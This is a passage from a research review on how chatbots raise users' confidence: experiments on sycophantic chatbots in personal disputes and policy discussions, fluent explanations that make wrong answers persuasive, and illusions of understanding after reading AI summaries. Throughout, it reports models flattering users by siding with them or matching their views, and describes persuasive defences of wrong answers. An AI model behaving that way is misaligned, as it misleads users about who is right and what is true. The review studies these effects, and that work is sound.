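Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. As with one-sided facts in a political discussion, the user hears more about their own reasons and less about anyone else's. But Cheng and colleagues found this difference in an exploratory analysis and did not vary it separately from approval, so they cannot say whether the approval or the missing perspective changed people's minds.

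The effect extended beyond ratings to the messages people wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This matters even if nobody can say exactly how sure a person should be about a quarrel, because people often have to accept that they might have been wrong before they apologise.

### Whether consensus can stand in for correctness

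Experiments on personal disputes can show that some people's judgments are wrong without showing which ones. In the live chats, people were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the two groups should have been in the right about equally often. The correct average rating was therefore the same for both groups. Their actual averages were 4.2 and 5.2, so at least one group was too sure or not sure enough.

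For the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues could use the forum's verdict to judge which group was mistaken. By that standard, everyone should have rated themselves below 4, the middle of the scale. People who read approval averaged more than 5, so they were clearly too convinced that they were right. People who read criticism averaged slightly below 4.

The forum's verdict is worth taking seriously because its users had no stake in the disputes. People usually describe their own quarrels in a way that favours them, so if a large group of strangers reads someone's account and still blames them, that person should probably reconsider. Cheng and colleagues also used judgments from paid online workers to check their measurements of how often models side with users, and reached similar conclusions.

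But a consensus can be wrong, especially about what people owe one another. Cheng and colleagues note that their human responses probably reflect American norms. A forum that values independence might blame someone for giving in to their parents, while people elsewhere might blame them for refusing. The forum's users may also have read one another's comments before judging, so their votes may not be independent. Like a chatbot, they knew only what the poster told them.

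The researchers chose posts on which the forum blamed the poster but GPT-4o did not. That makes sense for studying sycophancy, but it may also have selected disputes in which the poster had a reasonable case. Across 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster, 11 models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Some of those replies may have been defensible, but probably not most of them, given how readily models approve of users' actions in general.

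Only the participant and the chatbot judged the conflicts recalled in the live chats, so there was no consensus to compare their judgments with. Cheng and colleagues had asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, and some participants must have been in the right. Their greater conviction after talking to the sycophantic chatbot may have been justified, and the other chatbot may have persuaded some of them to apologise unnecessarily. The experiment shows that whether the chatbot was sycophantic affected how sure people were, but not that everyone who became surer was wrong to be.

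Another test of a chatbot is whether it gives consistent answers to both sides of a dispute. Naveed and Fain gave models 1,591 conflicts, told once from each person's perspective. By default, GPT-5.4-mini cleared both people of blame in 24.6% of the conflicts. The rate fell to 19.4% when the model was told to prioritise accuracy and rose to 62.7% when it was told to agree with users as much as possible.

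This test does not require anyone to decide who was right. If both people in a conflict consulted the strongly agreeable version, each would usually hear that they were not at fault, whatever had happened. The default version's figure is harder to interpret, because two people can fall out without either being to blame. The version that prioritised accuracy also cleared both sides fairly often, so some of these verdicts were probably reasonable.

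### When every chatbot makes people surer

The experiments on political opinions and personal disputes mostly compared chatbots that took the user's side with chatbots that opposed them. Naveed and Fain's opinion study used a less extreme comparison and found little difference in certainty. Its 200 participants discussed stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini.

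The average rise in certainty of 0.38 points, described earlier, did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.298). The table shows how often people became less certain and how often they changed their opinions.

| Version | Certainty fell | Opinion moved away from neutral | Opinion rating changed at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 13.9% | 19.0% | 36.1% |
| Default | 3.6% | 28.3% | 37.7% |
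| Mildly agreeable | 7.0% | 28.0% | 35.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 9.7% | 26.4% | 38.9% |

The odds of a fall in certainty were about five times as high with the objective version as with the default one. But the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14, and the corrected test across all four versions was just short of significance (p = 0.056).

Certainty fell more than twice as often with the strongly agreeable version as with the default. If agreement alone determined whether people kept their certainty, the strongly agreeable version should have produced the fewest falls. People may have found its constant agreement less convincing, or the difference may be due to chance. Each version had only about 150 discussions, so the default version's 3.6% represents five or six of them.

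People also changed their rating of the policy in about 37% of discussions. As in the number game, the average rise may therefore include some people whose original view weakened.

The default version's sycophancy could explain why the two agreeable versions did not raise average certainty further. On three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral, the default version matched the user's stated view 71.7% to 79.9% of the time. But this does not explain why average certainty was not clearly lower with the objective version, which matched users' views only 54.8% of the time on one of these sets.

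Other experiments suggest that default chatbots are less agreeable than they could be. In the political conversations, the sycophantic chatbot increased extremity, but the default one did not significantly increase it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that 62% of their default chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

The four versions may also have behaved more alike in the discussions than their instructions suggest. The objective version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, not to oppose the user, so it could agree with anyone who made a reasonable case, and people can make one for or against a four-day week. The agreeable versions matched users' views least often on political statements, and all three discussion topics were policy questions. So there is less reason to expect a large difference here than in the experiments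 by Cheng and colleagues, where one group heard approval and the other heard criticism.

It is also possible that any discussion makes people surer, as the research on conversations between people suggests, especially if they have to explain their position. Naveed and Fain asked participants to explain theirs before ending each conversation, even if their opinion had not changed.

The size of the rise gives this explanation some support. On a scale from 1 to 5, 0.38 points is nearly 10% of the range, more than twice the 4.04-point increase from the sycophantic chatbot in the political experiments. If the 4.04 points are the difference from the control group, they leave out any increase from chatting to an AI or rating an opinion twice. Naveed and Fain's figure includes both, because everyone in their study talked to a chatbot about the topics. People may also have had more room to become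 certain about single-use plastics than about gun control.

Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with no chat points in the same direction. They also found that chats were no more likely to change people's choices on tasks where they deliberated longer, so time alone probably does not explain the effects on choices. They did not report the same check for certainty.

The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect of sycophancy. An increase of 4 percentage points would be only about 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version, compared with about 270 per group in the first political experiment, so they could easily have missed a difference of that size.

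The small sample and the effect of discussion probably explain more of the result than the default version's agreeableness does. If most of the 0.38-point rise came from discussing the topics, it would appear with all four versions, and a small additional effect of sycophancy would be hard to detect. The result is therefore compatible with the effects Rathje and colleagues found, but is evidence against a large difference between ordinary chatbots and more agreeable ones in short policy discussions.

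The objective version's tone may also have mattered. It was instructed to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, while the agreeable versions were instructed to be warm. People rated it as less respectful than the other three versions, with an average of 3.66 out of 5 compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one, and they trusted it less than the default. Some people may have become less certain because it raised a good objection, and others because the conversation was uncomfortable. Naveed and Fain changed tone and agreement together, so they cannot separate these two explanations. The experiments on personal disputes varied tone separately and found it had little influence on people's judgments, which makes the objections the more likely cause.

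## How long, fluent and assured answers raise confidence

A chatbot's style can also make its users more confident. People tend to take a long, readable and assured answer as a sign that the writer knows the subject, but a chatbot can write this way even when it is wrong.

### Why style works as a sign of correctness

When a person writes a long, fluent, assured answer, that is some evidence that they are right. Someone who knows little about tax law will struggle to write three clear paragraphs about it and will probably hedge. Suppose people write this kind of answer 60% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong. The answer is then three times as likely to come from someone who is right, so it should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 75%. If a chatbot writes this way 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong, a reader who judges it as if it were a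 person will still move to 75%, when their confidence should have stayed at 50%.

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes a "fluency trap", in which readers go on trusting fluent text as if it took effort to produce. In an experiment with 81 people, the average rating was 6.28 for fluent falsehoods and 5.78 for true texts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison alone doesn't show that fluency was why the falsehoods were rated about as highly as the true texts, since readers might also miss a falsehood in clumsy prose.

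Readability can also affect how confident people are in their own work. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who edited AI-written scientific abstracts were more confident in their edits than authors who edited human-written ones. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers took into account how readable the authors found the text. Yet when authors didn't know who had written the draft, reviewers were about as likely to accept the edited AI abstracts as the edited human ones. The researchers did not vary readability separately, so authors may also have rated a text as more readable because they felt confident about it.

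Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models defend wrong answers so convincingly. People who compare answers during training tend to prefer detailed ones, so training favours detail. And once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right. They point out that the reader's expertise matters, since medical terms may convince a patient but a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

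### How well people judge a model's answers

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 people could judge from a model's text whether its answer was right. They used three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so the general pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. For short-answer trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the model's explanation but not these probabilities.

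The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The researchers measured it by comparing the calibration error of each, which is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

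| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own confidence | 10 points | 15 points | 14 points |
| Calibration error, people reading default explanations | 26 points | 29 points | 17 points |
| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 15 points | 23 points | 11 points |
| Discrimination, model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Discrimination, people reading default explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
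| Discrimination, people reading matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance (50%) at telling which answers were right. The models' own confidence was a much better guide, but little of that information came through in the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error came mainly from trusting the models too much.

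The choice of questions probably made this overconfidence look worse. The researchers picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence, including many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions matters less for discrimination, because people still had to work out which answers were wrong.

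In the second experiment, 179 people read answers in nine styles, in which the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, so the extra text did not help people recognise right answers.

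Longer explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of additional reasons. Either way, people became more confident without getting better at judging the answers. They were also much more confident when the model wrote that it was sure than when it wrote that it was not.

For the matched wording rows in the table, the researchers kept only the ratings where the model's tone happened to fit its own confidence, such as "not sure" when GPT-3.5's confidence was 65% or lower. No participant used a chatbot that matched its tone this way. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 20 points and discrimination was 65%, still better than with default explanations.

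Matched wording did not help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most people knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

All these confidence ratings were about the AI's answer, not about a belief that people already held.

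### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured people's confidence in their own final answers. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The reply gave an answer alone or with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

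| Theta's reply | Confidence (1–7), Theta right | Confidence (1–7), Theta wrong | Accuracy, Theta right | Accuracy, Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.55 | 4.92 | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 5.26 | 5.47 | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 5.50 | 5.43 | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 5.83 | 5.61 | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. On average across right and wrong replies, explanations raised confidence by 0.63 points but accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Sources raised confidence slightly more, by 0.73 points, but raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. More of the extra confidence from sources was therefore probably justified, although the confidence and accuracy scales are not directly comparable.

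When Theta gave only an answer, people were more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what participants would have guessed, and this agreement may explain some of their confidence.

Sources helped people catch mistakes partly because some people read them. Participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though the people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. Several participants also wrote that Theta seemed more credible simply because it listed sources. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but fake or irrelevant ones could raise confidence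 without helping anyone find the right answer.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions arose by chance, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

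### Which explanations help people catch errors

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

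Five groups of 25 people saw answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation that defended the answer, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations afterwards.

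| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | (no explanation) |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 72.4% |

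People rated the one-sided explanation helpful most often, but they also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. The two-sided explanation was the most useful for catching errors. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations and full reasoning persuade people without informing them. Every kind of explanation helped people separate right answers from wrong ones better than the answer alone. Full reasoning helped as much as the two-sided explanation, but in a different way, by making people accept more right answers without making them reject more wrong ones. The case against one-sided explanations is stronger, since people who saw them accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation.

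The helpfulness ratings measured whether participants felt an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, not whether it helped them catch errors. A clear defence of a wrong answer can still make people feel they understand, but to catch the error they need a reason to doubt the answer. The one-sided explanation could not show how the AI had reached its answer, because another model had written it afterwards.

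When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers in the unhelpful cases were wrong, so people may have noticed a flaw in the reasoning. But they rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

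These results show which answers people accepted, not how sure they were. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measured both confidence and accuracy as 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The explanations came in the second phase of the study, so practice may account for part of the rise.

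Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.70 when the AI explained its verdict and 5.78 when it explained its uncertainty. Confidence started high, so it had less room to rise than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how closely people's confidence followed their accuracy.

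### When the AI's confidence spreads to the user

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's confidence averaged about 5.9 when the AI's stated certainty was high and 5.6 when it was not. The difference is reasonable if the AI is right more often when it states high certainty.

Showing a model's uncertainty can also lower people's confidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no information about the model's uncertainty rated their confidence in their final answers at 4.25 out of 5 on average. Some ways of displaying uncertainty lowered that average to 4.09 or 3.96. The effect did not differ significantly between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, so there was no clear sign that the displays made people doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

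A model can also remove doubt expressed in the original text. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested what happens when AI systems repeatedly pass a text to one another. Cautious wording became more assertive, and readers found the final version more credible than the original. Their intentions to act on the information did not change as much.

In their income-prediction experiment, Li and colleagues found a lasting shift in participants' confidence towards the AI's. Participants rated their confidence in each prediction before they saw what the AI had predicted, so their general level of confidence had changed, not just their confidence in answers the AI supported.

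The AI answered 80% of the questions correctly, which justified its average confidence of about 80%. Participants working without its help answered about 64% correctly, and this did not change significantly over the experiment. During the joint stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. The closer their confidence came to the AI's, the worse their calibration became. Another 25 were more confident than the AI, and their calibration improved as their confidence moved towards the AI's.

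Before working with the AI, more confident participants were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. During and after the joint stage, the correlation was close to zero, so people's confidence had become a poorer guide to who was good at the task. In the group that used the AI as an adviser, people with poorer calibration also rejected its correct advice more often. This fits the finding that confident people are harder to correct, although it is only a correlation.

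The AI had more influence on final decisions, which people made after seeing its prediction. In the adviser group, participants' average confidence differed from the AI's by about 8 points for their first answers and 3 points for their final ones. People whose role was only to watch the AI decide also moved towards its level of confidence.

Li and colleagues had no group that worked alone throughout, so practice could explain some of the rise in confidence. Practice is less likely to explain why some people who started more confident than the AI became less so, although extreme ratings may move towards the middle over time anyway. An experiment with a less confident AI would show whether people's confidence also falls towards the AI's. The AI in their study was a simple prediction program that displayed its confidence as a percentage. Chatbots usually express confidence in words, although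 Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that people respond to these too.

People sometimes do not adopt an AI's confidence, especially when the AI accuses someone of lying. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, which was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Both the AI and the participants gave their verdicts on a scale that, after conversion, runs from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true).

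People rated accounts that the AI called lies an average of 19 points closer to true than the AI did, but rated accounts it called true only 5 points closer to a lie. The more confident the AI was in an accusation, the further people's ratings were from its own.

Part of this pattern could come from the scale itself. Suppose a person always answers halfway between 50, which means undecided, and the AI's score. If the AI hesitantly calls an account a lie, with a score of 46, the person will answer 48, which is 2 points from the AI's score. If the AI confidently calls it a lie, with a score of 6, the person will answer 28, which is 22 points away. The person's answer is further from the AI's score in the confident case, even though the AI has made them much surer that the account is a lie.

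This does not explain the whole result. When the researchers measured only the size of the differences, not their direction, people's judgments were further from the AI's verdict the more confident it was, but only when it judged an account false. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people are aware of the social harm of a false accusation and usually assume others are honest. This caution made people less accurate when the AI was good. The more accurate AI alone scored 90% at telling true accounts from false ones, while people who saw its verdicts scored 76%.

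Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to move further from its verdicts. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject have less reason to trust their own judgment over its answer, so they may more readily become as confident as the answer sounds.

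## Feeling that one understands after reading an AI explanation

A clear explanation can make people surer of an answer and also make them feel that they understand the subject. A student may correctly accept a chatbot's statement that inflation reduces the value of savings, but wrongly believe that they can now explain how inflation works. Psychologists began measuring this kind of mistake about 20 years before chatbots became common.

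### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the name "illusion of explanatory depth" to people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
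3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of the items again.

In several versions of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. The usual account is that explaining makes them notice gaps in their knowledge. Someone who has used zippers all their life can picture the slider joining two rows of teeth, but when they try to write down how it makes the teeth lock, they may find they don't know.

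People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One possible reason is that people notice straight away when they can't name a capital city, but may confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a Bluetooth speaker, and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A chatbot's answer can be correct and complete for that purpose and still leave the reader thinking they know more about the mechanism than they do.

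More recent experiments cast doubt on the idea that people lower their ratings only because they find specific gaps. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to rate their understanding of six things, explain one of them, and rate all six again. Across three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people, trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of the others. For example, after trying to explain a zipper, people gave lower ratings to their understanding of how snow forms.

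In the last two experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, and in the first of these experiments they fell about half as much as the ratings of people who gave an explanation. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from rating the same thing twice. Meyers and colleagues suggest that failing to explain one thing may make people doubt the rest of their knowledge, or that the illusion may be general overconfidence.

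The size of the drop in someone's rating of their own understanding is a poor measure of how much they had overestimated it. They might lower their rating after explaining a zipper perfectly, or not lower it after giving a wrong explanation without noticing. Researchers have to check the explanations to find out who was mistaken.

### Searching the internet and self-rated knowledge

People can also become surer of their own understanding just by looking something up. In nine experiments, *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) found that people who had searched online for explanations rated their ability to answer questions on unrelated topics more highly than people who had not searched. Because the topics were unrelated, what people had just read could not have helped them answer those questions.

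The difference between people who searched the internet and people who didn't remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content seen, and even when searches failed to turn up an answer. One experiment checked whether people were rating how well they could answer with the internet's help. It told participants that more brain activity meant better explanations, then asked them to predict how active their own brain would be while they answered. Searchers still predicted more activity. Fisher and colleagues conclude that people mistake access to information for their own understanding of it.

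Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching. In the last experiment, some people did not search but saw a list of search results with short previews before reading. They became as confident as those who had searched, possibly because the previews made the explanations feel familiar.

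This makes it hard to predict how chatbots compare with search engines. If people confuse having access to information with understanding it, a chatbot should raise their ratings of their own understanding at least as much, because it answers almost anything immediately. If the effect comes from skimming previews, a chatbot that gives one answer directly may raise them less.

In the experiments by Fisher and colleagues, searching raised people's ratings of their own knowledge without a corresponding gain in knowledge. This does not show that searchers rated themselves too highly, because people who had not searched may have underestimated what they knew. Only a test of the participants' explanations could settle this.

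### Comparing felt understanding with a test

People can answer a question correctly without understanding why the answer is right. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes an example from the 1690s, when someone asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer but explained it with faulty reasoning that would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

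Suppose someone asks a chatbot why rising interest rates tend to lower house prices, reads the answer and feels they understand. Researchers could ask the person to explain it without the chatbot, to see whether they can reconstruct the causal steps. They could also ask the person to predict what would happen in a town where most buyers pay cash, to see whether they can apply those steps to a new case, or ask questions a week later to see whether they remember them.

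When researchers compare people who used a chatbot with people who learned another way, the participants' ratings of their own understanding and their test results can combine in several ways.

| Chatbot users' rating of their understanding | Chatbot users' test results | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Better | They feel they understand more, and they do |
| Higher | The same or worse | The chatbot inflated their ratings |
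| The same | Worse | They learned less and did not notice |
| Lower | Worse | They learned less and noticed |

In the last row, the chatbot users learned less, but there is no sign that the chatbot gave them an illusion of understanding. In the first row, their ratings may still have risen too much. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a test score of 70% are on different scales, so researchers cannot subtract one from the other. They can avoid this problem by having experts grade each person's explanation on the same scale the person used to rate it.

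The earlier experiment tested people on new cases by asking them to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. The model's explanations raised their confidence much more than their accuracy. This fits the pattern of inflated ratings, although the confidence was in their predictions rather than their understanding.

### Learning from chatbots and from web pages

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, compared what people learn from chatbots and from web search in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes several of these experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, read about it using either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote their advice.

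Google users might have found more facts, so the second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same information, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. To keep both groups on the same platform, the third experiment compared people using ordinary Google results with people using Google's AI summaries.

People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and writing. The advice they wrote was shorter and more alike from person to person. *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (Price, 2025) reports that other people were also less likely to adopt it. The 1,501 evaluators, who did not know how each writer had learned, rated the advice based on AI summaries as less helpful and less informative. Adding web links to ChatGPT's answers did not remove the difference. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only about one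 in four of the roughly 800 participants in that experiment clicked on a link.

People who used AI summaries also said they had learned fewer new things, so both their ratings and their results were lower, as in the last row of the table. The experiments are therefore evidence that people learn less deeply from AI summaries, but not that the summaries inflate their sense of understanding. People seem to have noticed the difference, though they may not have realised how large it was.

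It is also somewhat unclear how much less the participants learned. Melumad and Yun judged the depth of people's knowledge mainly from the advice those people wrote and their self-reports, and someone who puts less effort into writing can produce thinner advice from the same knowledge. Participants were not paid more for better advice. A test with right and wrong answers would separate what people knew from how much of it they wrote down.

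An earlier paper, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), also found that students who researched a scientific question with a language model reported less mental effort than students who used a search engine, but explored the question in less depth. Less effort could inflate students' ratings of their own understanding if they take ease as a sign of understanding. It could also lower those ratings, as in Melumad and Yun's experiments, if people judge how much they have learned by how hard they worked.

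*More polished, not necessarily more learned* (2025) describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement with the material than before, but did worse on a knowledge test than students who used traditional methods. This mismatch between their reports and their results is closer to an illusion. However, the students reported how engaged they were, not how well they understood, and students can be absorbed in a subject that they know they find confusing.

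Chatbots can also improve learning, in which case students would be right to feel that they understand more. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026) combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids based on language models, with 955 participants. The aids raised knowledge test scores by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. The trials differed so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a large loss (−0.81) to a very large gain (1.88), and the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy* cites four larger meta-analyses from 2025 that also found generally positive effects on learning.

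These results don't necessarily conflict with Melumad and Yun's. A learning aid may ask students questions and respond to their mistakes over a whole course, which a single summary doesn't do. Students who used a good tutor and people who read a summary could report the same rise in understanding, even if only the students understood more.

### Explanations of how an AI reached its answer

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured how well people felt they understood charts, but did not test their understanding. The charts were designed to show what influenced an AI's prediction. One example was a photograph of a circuit board with the area the AI identified as defective marked in yellow. Many people find such charts hard to read. The 128 participants saw charts for seven situations, including credit risk and heart attacks, once without a written explanation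 and once with one by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Some participants saw the version with the explanation first and others saw it second, in case the order mattered.

With the explanations, people's average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, a gain of 0.35 points. The gain ranged from 0.19 points for a chart about predicting people's jobs, which most people already felt they understood, to 0.53 for the circuit board. An earlier version with 63 people and explanations by GPT-4o produced a gain of 0.43.

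The result is consistent, but Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have improved people's understanding or only given them the illusion of it. People with less experience of such charts gained more, which fits both possibilities because they had more to learn and were less able to notice a bad explanation.

Some of the gain was probably real, since someone who doesn't know what the yellow area means can learn it from one sentence. But they rated a statement about the model, not the chart, and someone who learns that yellow marks a suspected defect still doesn't know how the AI recognises one. The explanation of the circuit board even included the caveat that the chart shows where the AI detected a problem but not why the problem occurred.

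Researchers could separate these possibilities with a comprehension test, asking people to predict how the AI would judge a new circuit board. They could also show some people a text that sounds like an explanation but contains nothing useful. If that text also raised ratings by 0.35 points, people's feeling of understanding probably wouldn't come from the content of the real explanations.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested understanding in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, although their explanations did not come from a language model. They gave 200 people four kinds of explanation of simple prediction programs. For each one, participants judged one statement about something the explanation conveyed and one about something it left open, then rated their confidence in each judgment.

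Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if their income had been £2,000 higher. The applicant now knows one change that would have been enough. They could easily conclude that income is the most important factor in the bank's decisions, though the explanation doesn't show that.

The kinds of explanation that people understood more easily were also the ones they most often read too much into. When people judged statements about something the explanation conveyed, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. But when a statement was about something the explanation left open, people who misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognized that it left the point open.

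If researchers test an AI explanation by asking readers only about facts in the text, a clear explanation will look successful even when readers have drawn false conclusions from it. Questions about new cases are more likely to reveal those conclusions, because readers have to use them to answer.

### Illusions of understanding in science

Experts can have illusions of understanding too. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They warn of three illusions that could arise when scientists use AI to summarise research, stand in for human participants, analyse very large datasets or help judge other scientists' work.

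| Illusion | What scientists may wrongly believe |
|---|---|
| Explanatory depth | They understand something deeply because an AI can model or summarise it |
| Exploratory breadth | They are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools |
| Objectivity | An AI has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its data and its developers |

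Messeri and Crockett start from the idea that people understand little alone, rely on what others know, and easily mistake that shared knowledge for their own. They expect scientists to rely on AI in the same way, because it seems to offer a way around their limited time and biases. If everyone comes to trust AI as a source, research may narrow to the questions and methods that AI handles well. They call this a scientific monoculture, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop. Scientists with different methods and backgrounds often notice what others have missed, so a field that loses this variety is less likely to discover its illusions of understanding.

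The evidence for the first step is fairly good. The search experiments show that access to information can raise people's ratings of their own knowledge, although familiarity may explain some of the effect. Whether AI has the same effect is less clear, since people who learned from AI summaries reported learning less. The later steps concern how whole fields change, which experiments on individual readers cannot test.

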